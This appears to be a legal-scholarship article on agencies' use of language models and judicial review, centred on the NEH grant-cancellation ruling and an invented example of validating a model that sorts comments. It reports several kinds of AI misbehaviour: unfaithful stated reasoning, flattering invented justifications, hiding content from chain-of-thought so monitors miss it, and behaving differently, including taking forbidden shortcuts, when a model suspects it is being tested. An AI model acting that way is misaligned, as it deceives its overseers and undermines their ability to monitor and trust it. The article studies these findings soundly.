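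A model's account of its own calculation can be misleading. Barez and colleagues describe two examples from Lindsey and colleagues, who traced the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked to add 36 and 59, the model partly relied on something like a memorized table of approximate sums, but it wrote that it had added the digits and carried the one. In the other example, the model was given a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. It wrote out several steps that ended in 4, including an intermediate value of 0.8, but the trace showed that it had worked backward from 4 to find a value that would lead there.

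## Agencies use language models and a court rules on one, 2025 and 2026

Federal agencies were adopting language models while researchers were still running these experiments. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, counted 282 uses of generative AI (software that produces text or images) at 11 agencies in 2024, up from 32 a year earlier. Many such uses will never reach a judge. One that did began in 2025, when two officials used ChatGPT, OpenAI's language model, to help choose which humanities grants to cancel.

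### Comments, drafts and contracts

An agency that proposes a rule may receive thousands of comments and must answer the significant ones. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses generative AI to judge whether each commenter supports, opposes or is neutral about a proposal, as Lee reported in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). The Department of Transportation uses AI agents to sort comments and detect their sentiment.

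A comment's sentiment is a poor guide to whether an agency must answer it. Such a tool could have correctly labeled Ralph Striker's analysis of the cement kiln tests "opposed", but EPA would still have had to respond to his arithmetic.

Agencies have also tried using language models to write rules. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. Outsiders have had trouble finding out how common this is. The law firm Mintz (2025) describes a lawsuit accusing agencies, including the Department of Housing and Urban Development, of missing the legal deadline to release records about AI in rulemaking.

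The Department of Veterans Affairs used a language model to screen contracts in early 2025, according to ProPublica. An engineer from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House unit created that January to cut spending, wrote a program that gave the model roughly the first 10,000 characters of each contract and prompted it to assess whether the department could do without the contract. The program labeled more than 2,000 contracts "munchable". It also valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth about $35,000.

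The engineer told ProPublica that he would never recommend running his code and simply following its output. ProPublica found that the department had canceled at least two dozen of the contracts on the list, but this doesn't prove that the model's answers were the reason. Staff could check a price against the contract, but checking whether a hospital needs a particular service takes someone who knows the hospital.

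### Federal policy and the warnings about it

In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which told agencies to use more AI and publish a yearly inventory of their uses. It sets stricter rules for "high-impact" uses, in which a system's output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems in advance, assess their impact in writing, monitor them, and give people a way to appeal where appropriate. The inventory describes only what each tool is for, but a judge reviewing a decision would need the prompts and answers behind it.

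President Trump also signed an order in 2025 telling agencies to buy AI that is "ideologically neutral" and not "woke", according to Government Executive (2026). J.B. Branch of the advocacy group Public Citizen told the outlet he worried about biased output if officials used Grok. Critics say Grok has produced racist comments and answers that match the opinions of its creator, Elon Musk.

Public Citizen (2026) opposes any use of AI in rulemaking but recommends safeguards because it expects agencies to use AI anyway. It notes that the Administrative Conference of the United States has suggested that agencies "might prioritize transparency" to help others review decisions based on AI, but this suggestion leaves the choice to the agencies.

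At a July 2025 event, former officials and academics warned that relying too much on AI to develop regulations could lead to bad decisions and lawsuits, according to Government Executive's *Artificial intelligence could supercharge Trump's deregulatory push, but experts flag shortfalls* (2025). *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) notes that the administration has been slashing the federal workforce. An agency that has lost specialists has more reason to use a model but fewer people to check its work.

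In August 2026 former federal officials told Lee that courts might overturn agency actions associated with AI. Lee's interviewees included Betsy Southerland, a former director of science and technology in EPA's water office. The Administrative Procedure Act requires agencies to make reasoned decisions, but Hans van Oostrom, who directs an AI center at the University of Florida, said people generally can't tell how most current AI systems reach their conclusions.

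The risk depends on what the agency uses the model for. If a model only sorts the comments, officials can still write their own reasons for the rule, and a judge can review those. The risk is much greater if the model's answer is the only reason anyone can give.

### How DOGE chose which grants to cancel

Congress created the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) in 1965 to support scholarship, museums and teaching. Experts normally review grant applications, a council of private citizens makes recommendations, and the agency's chair decides. An official who had worked there for about two decades could recall only "a couple" of canceled grants, and in the examples he remembered, the recipients had broken the grant terms.

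Between April 1 and 3, 2025, the government canceled more than 1,400 NEH grants worth over $100 million. Three scholarly associations, the Authors Guild and several grant recipients sued. On May 7, 2026, Judge Colleen McMahon of the federal trial court in Manhattan ruled for them in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

The cancellations followed orders from President Trump to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), as far as the law allowed. NEH staff rated each grant awarded since January 2021 as high, medium, low or "not applicable". Two DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, then took over. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government or judged humanities projects before. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants" and "gay", and listed some of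 the results as "Craziest Grants".

Fox used ChatGPT to look for more grants to cancel among those the staff had marked "not applicable". He submitted the short description of each grant from a spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told ChatGPT to answer in fewer than 120 characters, beginning with yes or no and adding a brief explanation. Fox did not define DEI and admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT understood it. He and Cavanaugh did not read the grant applications.

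Fox copied the answers into the lists of grants to cancel, in a column headed "DEI Rationale". The NEH's acting chair, Michael McDonald, received these lists but did not know that ChatGPT had written the rationales. On April 1 he emailed Fox that canceling a grant was unjustified if its rationale made clear that it had no DEI component, but added, "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his advice and spared only about 40 grants from the Biden years, mostly for archival projects such as George Washington's papers.

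### What ChatGPT answered

McMahon counted 1,057 grants that the government had marked as related to DEI and canceled for that reason. She found many of the explanations incoherent:

| Project | ChatGPT's reason for linking it to DEI |
|---|---|
| Digitizing recordings of Boston Pops concerts from 1958 to 1979 | It would share "valuable cultural heritage" |
| Restoring a Dutch colonial house in Albany, New York | It would celebrate Dutch colonial architecture and culture |
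| A whaling museum's new pavilion with a full-size whale skeleton | The experience would be "inclusive and impactful" |
| Publishing the surviving inscribed laws of classical Rome | It would help people understand Roman history and law |
| A medical humanities program at Georgetown University | It would improve the well-being of students preparing for health careers |
| A history of how the plastics industry changed city building codes | The industry had influenced city officials |

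The plastics answer summarized the description and added "#DEI" without connecting the project to DEI. As quoted in the opinion, it was about 180 characters long, well over Fox's limit.

McMahon suggested that ChatGPT may have inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants, and made them up to satisfy him. That is possible, but the opinion cites no test of it, and ChatGPT did sometimes answer no. Fox's question was probably part of the problem, because almost any project about people relates "at all" to diversity if nobody defines diversity. The whaling museum's description also contained the word "inclusive", which may have been enough to produce a yes.

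ChatGPT linked one project about veterans to DEI but not another. The first was a series of discussions about Chinese Americans who had served in wars from World War II to Afghanistan. The second invited veterans, active-duty troops and residents of West Texas to discuss literature about war, and ChatGPT answered that it was not related to DEI because it "focuses on veterans".

McMahon concluded that the difference was ethnicity. She is probably right, but the descriptions also differed in other ways. A proper counterfactual test would have required resubmitting the first description, preferably many times, with only the veterans' ethnicity changed. Fox could have done this in minutes before anyone canceled a grant.

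### The government blames ChatGPT

The government argued that if anyone had classified grants by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT. McMahon called ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument" and refused to treat it as a separate actor. DOGE had picked the tool, written the prompt, decided what to look for and used the answers. Fox called the answers an "intermediary step", but neither he nor the government's lawyers could name a grant he had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT. McMahon held that when the government adopts an AI system's classifications in its official actions, they become the government's own "for constitutional purposes".

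In *Sierra Club v. Costle*, EPA officials weighed their model's results and made the decision themselves. In the NEH case, there was little sign that anyone at DOGE had weighed ChatGPT's answers, but McMahon still held the government responsible for them. An agency therefore can't defeat a constitutional claim by showing that its staff gave little thought to a model's answer.

McMahon also relied on ChatGPT's explanations as evidence of why it had flagged particular grants. She wrote that in hundreds of cases the explanation made clear that ChatGPT had chosen the grant solely because it involved a particular race, gender or other protected trait. One of these grants was for a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black people during Reconstruction. ChatGPT's reason was that the event had "significantly impacted Black civil rights".

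The experiments on stated reasoning are a reason to doubt this inference, since a model's explanation may leave out what determined its answer. McMahon's suspicion that ChatGPT was inventing reasons to please Fox is another reason for doubt. But her conclusion did not depend on ChatGPT's explanations being faithful, because Fox had answered questions under oath before the ruling and she could establish the government's reasons from his testimony. Fox testified that he agreed with ChatGPT about the Colfax documentary because it was "focused on a singular race". He also defended canceling a film about Jewish women's slave labor during the Holocaust because it focused on Jewish culture and women's voices.

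### The records the government left out

The government first gave McMahon 27 documents as the administrative record. None of them mentioned ChatGPT, the keyword searches or how anyone had chosen the grants. In December 2025 she ruled that these documents were not the "whole record", which must include everything the decision-makers had considered directly or indirectly. She ordered the government to complete the record and let the plaintiffs seek more evidence. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents.

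Under that standard, Fox's prompt, the descriptions he submitted and the answers he received belonged in the record. This part of the case is probably the most useful to someone challenging an ordinary agency decision, because McMahon applied the general rules for review under the Administrative Procedure Act.

The letters canceling the grants did not mention DEI or ChatGPT either. One version said the grant no longer served the agency's needs and priorities, that it "materially fails to comply" with its terms, and that the NEH was redirecting money to further the President's agenda. Nobody had checked whether individual recipients had broken the terms of their grants. DOGE staff wrote the letters, typed McDonald's name at the bottom and sent them from outside the NEH's email system.

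McMahon quoted the Supreme Court's 2019 census ruling that agencies must give "genuine justifications" to explain why the government had to produce more records. She did not strike down the cancellations on the ground of pretext.

The evidence about ChatGPT survived because Fox had kept the prompt and answers in spreadsheets. If he had typed his questions into a chat window and saved nothing, the plaintiffs might have had much less to show McMahon. DOGE staff had also exchanged messages on Signal, which can delete messages automatically, and some of those were gone. McMahon refused to penalize the government for the loss because the plaintiffs had won without the messages and had not proved that anyone meant to hide evidence.

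### The grounds of the ruling

McMahon declared the cancellations unlawful on three grounds:

- They violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech. The government had withdrawn money from private writers and scholars because it associated their projects with DEI or with the Biden administration.
- They violated the guarantee of equal protection that courts read into the Fifth Amendment. The government had used race, ethnicity, national origin, religion, sex and sexual orientation to choose grants to cancel.
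- DOGE had no legal authority to make the decisions. Congress had given power over the grants to the NEH's chair, and DOGE was supposed only to advise.

On the third point, the government said that McDonald had made the final decision. McMahon didn't believe it, partly because McDonald could not say why some grants had survived when similar ones had not. She wrote that an official who can't explain such choices "plainly is not one who exercises meaningful decisionmaking authority". She was deciding who had acted, not whether the reasons were good enough, but the remark should worry any official who signs a list that a language model helped produce and can't say why a particular name is on it.

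She ordered the government to withdraw the cancellation letters and barred it from canceling the grants again on similar grounds. She did not order it to pay any money.

McMahon did not decide whether the cancellations were arbitrary and capricious, though some news reports said she had found that they were. The plaintiffs made that argument, and she repeats it on the second page of her opinion. Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* correctly reports the free speech and equal protection grounds for her ruling.

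McMahon left the claim under the Administrative Procedure Act undecided because of two emergency orders that the Supreme Court issued in 2025. The orders suggested that people challenging canceled grants under the Act may have to go to the Court of Federal Claims, which hears claims for money against the government. The Authors Guild and the grant recipients who sued with it conceded that the orders appeared to block their claim. Since they could get the same relief on other grounds, McMahon decided to wait until the Supreme Court ruled fully on the question.

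An earlier ruling may have added to the confusion. In 2025, before the evidence about ChatGPT came out, McMahon temporarily blocked the cancellations and said the plaintiffs would probably win under the Act, but only to the extent that the cancellations were unconstitutional.

### What McMahon did not decide

McMahon did not rule on whether an agency must explain how a language model reached its answers, how much testing the agency must do, whether it must define the terms in its prompts, or how carefully staff must review the output. She criticized Fox on several of these points, but only to explain why the cancellations were unconstitutional and who had really made them.

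McMahon wrote that it did not matter whether the DEI labels were correct, because the government had no right to cancel grants for expressing that viewpoint. She would presumably have reached the same result if ChatGPT had identified every DEI project correctly. The government had also picked grants by keyword and award date, without using ChatGPT, and she held those choices unconstitutional too.

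The ruling therefore offers little guidance for cases in which an agency uses a language model for a lawful purpose. Suppose the NEH asked a model to find grant recipients whose financial reports were overdue, and the model wrongly listed a museum that had filed on time. The case would not involve a viewpoint or protected trait, and the chair would have authority to act. The museum would have to rely on arguments that McMahon did not rule on, such as a claim that the agency's explanation ran counter to the evidence before it.

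The humanities plaintiffs would have had a strong case on those arguments too. Under *State Farm*, one ground for setting aside an agency's action is that the agency relied on factors Congress did not intend it to consider. Congress had told the NEH to support work reflecting the country's diversity and to give "particular regard" to traditionally underrepresented scholars and institutions, but DOGE treated those qualities as reasons to cancel grants.

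McMahon's ruling does not bind other judges, because she sits on a trial court. The American Council of Learned Societies has an appeal before the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, but it concerns a different part of the dispute. In 2025 McMahon dismissed claims about the closing of NEH offices and programs, and the council appealed that August, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*. The Second Circuit scheduled oral argument for May 29, 2026, according to ACLS (2026).

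In November 2025 another federal judge, Sara Ellis in Chicago, had already described a body-camera video in which an immigration agent gave ChatGPT a brief description and several images and asked it to write the narrative for a report. She wrote in a footnote that using ChatGPT for reports on the use of force undermined the agents' credibility and might explain why their reports did not match the videos. The agent had already acted, so ChatGPT could only supply an account afterwards, based on that limited material.

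## What an agency could show a court about a language model

Judge McMahon never had to decide how much testing or explanation would justify relying on ChatGPT. An agency that wants to use a language model lawfully therefore has to work from the older cases about pollution and price models. It can meet some of the courts' demands by keeping careful records and others only by checking the model's answers. Neither will do much to support a one-time policy choice. McGarity and Wagner's river model, which predicts fish kills, makes a useful comparison:

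| What courts ask for | River model | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions and data | The equation, its multipliers and the measurements | The prompt, the documents and the version, but perhaps not the training data |
| Explained method | A calculation anyone can redo | Settings and a log of answers, with reasoning that may not be faithful |
| Rational connection | Each step from nitrogen to dead fish | Which changes in the input change the answer |
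| Fit | Whether the equation suits this river | Error rates for each kind of case |
| Testing when challenged | Predictions compared with measurements | Answers compared with known correct ones |
| Admitted limits | Uncertain numbers and missing factors | Error rates, untested uses and what the vendor kept secret |

Suppose, as an invented example, that an agency proposes to restrict logging near streams and receives 20,000 comments. It instructs a language model to label each comment "specific" if it offers a fact, a calculation or a legal objection, and "general" if it only expresses support or opposition. Staff then read the specific comments in full and answer the significant ones, but only count the general ones.

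### Assumptions and data

In *Taking a Byte Out of Abusive Agency Discretion*, Barker (1986) wrote that agencies should publish the assumptions and method of their computer models, along with the source and possible bias of the data. Barker argued that the public could then examine a decision "without having to probe the administrators' minds", which courts seldom allow.

The logging agency could publish much of this. Its staff chose the two labels, wrote the instruction, picked the model and decided how much of each comment to send. Those choices are assumptions, like the ones in earlier computer models, and people can argue with them. A rancher might argue that a story about a flooded barn is a fact and that the instruction should make that clear. Justin Fox never defined DEI, so nobody could have argued with him about his definition.

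Decisions about how much text to send to the model are easy to overlook. The Veterans Affairs program read only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract. Sadhu and colleagues reported cutting Supreme Court opinions to their first 6,000 characters to limit computing. An agency that shortens comments is assuming that nothing important comes after the cut, and a judge would want to know the reason for that assumption.

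The training data is harder to show a court. In *Portland Cement* the court objected to evidence known only to the agency. With a rented model, the vendor may be the only one who knows what text the model learned from. In that case the agency can't publish the training data or directly answer Barker's question about bias in it.

How much the unknown training text matters depends on the task. The logging agency can check the labels for bias without knowing what the model was trained on. But if it asked the model whether logging warms streams and cited the answer as evidence, the finding would be based only on that unknown text.

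Secrecy about training data also makes comments from past rules less reliable as a test. The agency's published responses show which of those comments it considered significant, but the responses may have been in the training data, in which case a high score would show only that the model had memorized them. The new comments are safer test material because they did not exist when the vendor trained the model.

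### Method, logs and reruns

Barker thought the only realistic chance to review a complex model came "before, not after" it ran. One econometric model of the time had 1,600 equations, and nobody could check its results by hand. The situation is nearly reversed for a language model, because nobody can review its billions of parameters in advance, but people can check whether its answers are right.

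Challengers can check a language model's answers only if the agency keeps them. A useful log would hold each comment exactly as the model received it, the full instruction, the model's name and version, the settings, the date, the answer and any reasoning. At 300 words per comment, the reasoning for 20,000 comments would total six million words. A judge won't read all of that, but a timber company's lawyers could search it for their client's comment.

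The agency should keep the reasoning even though it may not be faithful, because it sometimes reveals a problem. But it may become less revealing. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), that many of the properties that help people monitor AI systems were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

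One reason is that models can now do more without writing anything down. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, GPT-6 Astra solved math problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out its work. The best earlier model managed only six-minute problems. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when researchers told them to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. Such a model presumably needs no written steps to decide whether a letter contains a factual claim.

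A vendor may also give its customers only a summary of the reasoning. Even the full text is an unreliable guide to the model's computation, and a summary could leave out more. In Young's experiment, final answers omitted most of the hints that appeared in the longer reasoning, and a summary could omit them too. An agency ought to find out before it signs a contract whether it will get the full text, and it should record in its log whether it kept the full text or a summary.

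A language model may label the same comment differently on a second run, because the software that picks each word can involve chance. Sadhu and colleagues dealt with this by running downloadable models on their own machines and fixing the seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. They also published the limit on the length of each answer. An agency with its own copy of a model could do the same and keep the copy for as long as a lawsuit lasted.

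An agency that rents a model depends on the vendor to keep the version it used available during litigation, which can last years. Judge McMahon ruled 13 months after the humanities grants were canceled, and the dispute over EPA's forecasts of power-plant fuel use was still in court in 2004, three years after the D.C. Circuit first sent them back. If the vendor retires or alters the version before a case ends, nobody can rerun it. The agency could ask for a contract that preserves access, or at least requires notice before the vendor withdraws or changes the version.

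An agency may not need reruns for everything. A US court reviewing a regulation normally works from the saved record, so a complete log would probably be enough for the logging comments. The Houston teachers' case suggests that people have a stronger claim to a rerun when a score determines their job or care.

### Checking a sample

Staff at the logging agency draw 400 of the 20,000 comments at random and label them without seeing the model's labels. They disagree with the model about 12 and, after a second look, decide that the model was wrong each time. The model's error rate in the sample is 3%.

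The rate for all 20,000 could be somewhat different, because another 400 comments would have contained a different number of errors. Statisticians express this with a confidence interval. If the agency repeated the sampling many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The Wilson formula works well when errors are rare:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

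Here *p* is the error rate in the sample, *n* is the number of comments checked, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *p* = 0.03 and *n* = 400, the formula gives (0.0348 ± 0.0174) ÷ 1.0096, or about 1.7% to 5.2%. In the whole set of comments, the model probably mislabeled between 345 and 1,035.

The Sixth Circuit wanted this kind of evidence from EPA in the Lake Erie case, a test of the model in the situation it was used for. Courts haven't set a permitted error rate, so the agency would still have to explain why 3% is good enough. It could do that by comparing the model with people. If two employees who label the same comments disagree about 5% of them, a 3% error rate looks respectable.

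The 3% error rate is accurate, but it would mislead a court if the agency reported it alone. All 12 errors were specific comments that the model had called general, and staff found only 60 specific comments in the sample. The model therefore missed 20% of the comments that the agency most needed to read. Its overall error rate was low because most comments were easy to classify.

A low error rate would not excuse a serious miss either, because the duty to answer significant comments has no allowance for error. A company whose detailed criticism went unread would show its letter to the judges, who would care little about how well the model sorted the other comments.

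### Fit: one group of comments

Staff now look at who sent the 12 comments. Ten came from tribal governments, which sent 40 of the 400 comments in the sample. Their error rate is therefore 25%, with a 95% interval of about 14% to 40%. The error rate for everyone else is two out of 360, or about 0.6%.

Tribal governments sent about a tenth of the comments, or 2,000, so if errors fell at random, only one or two of the 12 would have been in their comments. The odds of ten or more being there by chance are below one in 100 million, which is too low to explain by the agency having compared many groups. The model has probably mislabeled about 500 of the tribal governments' comments.

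This is the situation in the cases about fit, such as the one in which EPA modeled MDI, a solid, as a gas. The logging agency would be in EPA's position if a tribe showed that the model had failed on the tribe's letters and the agency replied that 97% of the labels were correct.

The remedy takes little staff time if the agency looks for the problem early. Staff could read all 2,000 tribal comments themselves instead of using the model where it doesn't work. At five minutes a comment, that would take about 167 hours, compared with about 1,670 hours for the full 20,000. EPA lost *McLouth* after refusing to set aside its groundwater model in this way.

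### Finding out what the labels depend on

The agency still doesn't know why the model fails on these letters. The model's stated reasoning doesn't help, because for each of the ten it wrote that the letter expressed general opposition to logging near streams.

Staff begin with a sensitivity test. They reword the instruction in five ways that keep its meaning and run the 400 comments again with each version. They also rerun the original wording to see how many labels change by chance. The rerun changes two labels and the rewordings change six, so the labels are far steadier than the human rights verdicts in Sadhu and colleagues' rewording test. But none of the rewordings corrects any of the ten tribal errors.

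A counterfactual test comes closer to identifying the cause. Staff take the 40 tribal letters, replace each tribe's name with a county's, and change nothing else. The number of errors falls from ten to nine, so the sender's identity seems to make little difference. They then restore the names and move each letter's main objection from the end to the opening paragraph, and the number of errors falls to one.

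The agency's program sent the model only the first 10,000 characters of each comment. The tribal governments had written long letters that began with the history of their treaties and stated their objections to the rule many pages later, so the model never received those objections. Its reasoning may have been faithful, since the first 10,000 characters expressed only general opposition. Even a faithful chain of thought would not have revealed the cut, but a log of the model's exact input would have.

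If the errors had fallen from ten to two when staff changed the names, the model would have been treating the same objection differently depending on who made it. That would have been a much worse problem for the agency, because a court could see it as reliance on a factor Congress did not intend the agency to consider, and the tribes might also have a discrimination claim.

Tests like these are probably the closest an agency can get to showing a rational connection inside a language model. They show which features of the input an answer depends on, though not why. They also need more cases than researchers often use. With the 30 human rights cases that Sadhu and colleagues gave each model, the interval for one model's rate of changed verdicts ran from 13.8% to 48.3%. To estimate that rate to within five percentage points, an agency would need up to about 385 cases.

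The rest of the connection lies outside the model. In the logging example, a label only determines who reads a letter in full, and the agency's reasons for the rule come from the people who read the letters. Judges can follow those reasons in the ordinary way, but they could not if the agency asked the model to decide whether the objections were correct and then printed its replies.

### Consistency from one question to the next

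Many people send agencies edited copies of the same letter. If 500 fishing clubs submit versions of one complaint about silt, a model might label 480 of them specific and 20 general. Missing those 20 would do no harm, because the agency would already have answered the same objection, but the same inconsistency would matter a great deal if the 500 were applicants for a benefit.

A high score on single questions does not rule this out. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture without steam rising from them. The questions were grouped in families of four close variants, and each was asked repeatedly. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When every repeat of every variant in a family had to be right, their scores ranged from 80.5% to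 92.4%, with an average of 85.8%.

Given several tries, these five models could solve every family, but they did not do so every time. Some of the other models were far less consistent. Across all 18, the gap between what a model could solve at least once in four tries and what it solved every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

These figures probably overstate how often a model would make mistakes on ordinary agency work, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong. Also, 73% of the wrong answers involved looking at pictures, where extra reasoning helped much less than it did with text. The logging agency could mostly ignore that weakness for typed comments, but it would need to check a separate sample of scanned letters, maps and charts.

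Running a model several times reduces random errors but not consistent ones. Suppose a model mislabels 3% of comments at random. If the agency runs it three times and takes the majority label, the error rate falls to about 0.3%, because at least two of the three runs would have to be wrong. Repetition wouldn't correct the errors on the tribal letters, which get the same wrong label every time because the objection isn't in the text the model receives.

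### Why testing works for repeated tasks and not for one-time choices

Staff compared the model's labels for the logging comments with labels they knew were right, and could expect the error rate to hold for similar comments. None of these checks required the model's reasoning to be faithful. The D.C. Circuit accepted this sort of evidence when it let EPA rely on Altman's bankruptcy formula, which had a known error rate, without asking for a theory of why companies fail.

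The law professor Cary Coglianese argues in The Regulatory Review's *Administrative Law and AI's Overconfidence* that an agency may use an AI tool even for important tasks if it can show that the tool performs as intended. Where the task is specific and repeatable, the agency can compare the tool's results with real-world benchmarks or with people's decisions. Coglianese also says that deliberately refusing to use a tool that has proved better than people would "almost certainly" be arbitrary. That seems too strong, because the D.C. Circuit deferred to EPA in the case about lead in gasoline on whether a better model was worth its cost, and an agency might have good reasons, such as vendor secrecy, to keep a slightly less accurate method.

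But Coglianese thinks this kind of validation fails for one-of-a-kind decisions, and on this point the argument is convincing. When asked, ChatGPT recommended that EPA lower its ozone standard from 70 parts per billion to 60. EPA sets essentially one national standard for each pollutant, so there is no set of earlier ozone decisions with known correct answers to score the model against. Whether 60 is right depends on the consequences of each option and how much weight to give them.

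A single correct answer would not show that a language model is reliable either. Coglianese recounts that before the college football games on New Year's Day 2026, Google's Gemini listed Indiana as having won the Rose Bowl and Georgia as having won the Sugar Bowl. Indiana went on to win but Georgia lost, and someone who had checked only the Rose Bowl would have thought the model reliable.

Agencies have long used models for one-time choices that nobody could test in advance, as EPA did with its long-range forecast in *Sierra Club v. Costle*. But EPA could set out that model's assumptions and defend them one at a time, as Leventhal had required of an untested model in the natural gas case.

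An agency can support a model by testing its results or by explaining how it reaches them. Test results alone can be enough to support a language model that labels comments. If the model is asked to choose an ozone standard, there are no test results, and its written reasons don't explain its choice unless someone shows that they produced it. Even then, EPA would have to show that the evidence supports those reasons.

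An agency can often separate testable tasks from a larger decision. EPA could have a model extract the ozone exposure, the number of patients and the measured health effect from 3,000 studies, then check a sample, as the logging agency did, and publish the error rate for each of the three items. Officials would still have to choose between a standard of 60 and 70 parts per billion. Coglianese says they would have to support that choice with much the same work as before, by comparing the effects of alternative standards and explaining their decision.

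### When the model may know it is a test

Anyone who validates a model assumes that it behaves the same way in a test as in use. Nobody had to worry about this with CRSTER, which calculated sulfur dioxide concentrations the same way whether or not anyone meant to check the result. There is now reason to worry that some language models behave differently when they are being tested.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) draws on pre-release tests of models. In one of these tests, 凤凰网科技 reports, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. A model that considers whether it is being evaluated may not believe that it is, and even if it does, it may not act differently.

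Anthropic's examination of Mythos 5.2 suggests that the model sometimes acts on its belief that it is being tested. In 43% of the audit transcripts, an automated judge using readings from inside the model found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic says very little about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

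Two small pieces of evidence conflict on whether telling a model that it is being tested changes its behavior. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) studied six models at OpenAI that met warnings or obstacles during long tasks. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found that Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden kind of shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when one added line described the task as part of a benchmark. With the same line, the previous version's rate fell only from 57% to 53%.

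The results may be compatible. The added line told Fable 5.2 both that it was being tested and that the benchmark measured how agents behave. Hsu and Arnesen also found that naming an evaluation's purpose changed the results substantially, with the correct purpose and an incorrect one moving them in opposite directions. Still, peralice's experiment took a couple of days and used a single artificial task, and peralice describes the findings as very tentative.

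A test can also make a model look worse than it is. All six models that Hsu and Arnesen studied did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real use, and the gap was largest for the models that most often misidentified the test's purpose. An agency therefore doesn't know whether the real error rate is higher or lower than the measured one, so it can't correct the measured rate by adding a few points.

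The logging agency's main check avoids most of this problem. The model had labeled all 20,000 comments before staff drew their sample, so it could not have treated the 400 sampled comments differently. An agency that wants similar evidence before it relies on a model can run the model on real incoming cases for a few months while staff still decide them, then compare the model's answers with the staff's decisions.

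A model could more easily distinguish staged tests from ordinary work. A letter may read oddly after a tribe's name is replaced with a county's, and a batch of 40 such letters sent on a Sunday with a new instruction doesn't look like ordinary work. Staff could mix the altered letters into normal batches and keep the usual instruction. They would still need staged tests because some failures are too rare to appear in a sample of real cases. For example, only one comment in 20,000 might contain a hidden instruction to the model.

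Most of this evidence comes from agents in tests of safety or honesty, where a model could gain by cheating or lose by getting caught. It may not apply to labeling letters about streams. If an opponent cited it against the logging agency without any evidence about the agency's own model or task, the challenge would probably fail, as did the companies' complaint about short chimneys in the *Appalachian Power* litigation. An agency would have more to explain if it had tested its model only in a staged exercise, on a task where the model could gain by cheating.

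### Admitting the limits

With these results, the logging agency could write a fairly candid account. In it, the agency would name the model and version, print the instruction, and report that the model missed about a fifth of the specific comments in the sample. It would explain that the program had cut long letters short, that staff then read every tribal comment in full, and that the agency corrected the program and checked a fresh sample of the other comments. It would also state that the vendor had not disclosed the training data and that nobody had tested the model on scanned maps.

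Disclosing problems would help the agency only if it had also acted on them. EPA lost the sewage sludge case after it admitted a problem and did nothing about it. If the agency published a notice reporting a 20% miss rate but had not read the missed letters, the notice would be its opponents' best evidence.

But the agency sorts comments after the comment period closes, so nobody can object to the sorting while it could still make a difference, unless the agency describes its plan when it proposes the rule. Before the program cut off any letters, a tribal government that read such a plan could have pointed out that 10,000 characters would barely cover the treaties.

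## Whether an official can adopt a language model's reasoning as the agency's own

So far the logging agency has used its model only to sort letters. Suppose an official there asks it whether to ban logging within 15 or 30 meters of streams. The model recommends 30 meters and gives four reasons, each with a reference to the administrative record. The official looks up the references, finds that the evidence supports all four reasons, agrees with them and signs the rule.

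The agency could argue that the reasons became its own when the official adopted them, and that nobody needs to know how the model arrived at them. If courts accept this argument, most of the evidence that a model's stated reasoning can be unfaithful won't matter, because the agency will be relying on the official's judgment.

### The case for adoption

The argument depends on four claims:

- A court reviews the reasons an agency gave when it acted, wherever the ideas came from.
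- The official checked the reasons against the record, and they are sound.
- The official believes them, so they aren't a pretext.
- The official had the authority to decide and used it.

*Chenery* and *Morgan* support the claim about what courts review, and the D.C. Circuit let EPA keep a 70% minimum for scrubbers, a figure that began as something like a hunch. Whether the official really checked the reasoning, believed it and made the decision is a question of fact, and a court will usually presume that the official did. An article in Notice & Comment, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, similarly argues that the Administrative Procedure Act lets agencies use computer tools that "even recommend policy choices", as long as the final rule is the product of reasoned judgment.

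Coglianese and Lehr (2019), in *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance*, defended an earlier generation of machine learning on related grounds. They reasoned that if judges don't need to look into officials' minds, judges needn't worry much about being unable to see how an algorithm works inside. They compared an algorithm to a thermometer. An inspector who penalizes someone for storing food too warm has to show that the thermometer is accurate and that the inspector used it properly. They thought an agency would usually win by showing that its algorithm had a lawful goal, worked correctly and served its intended use.

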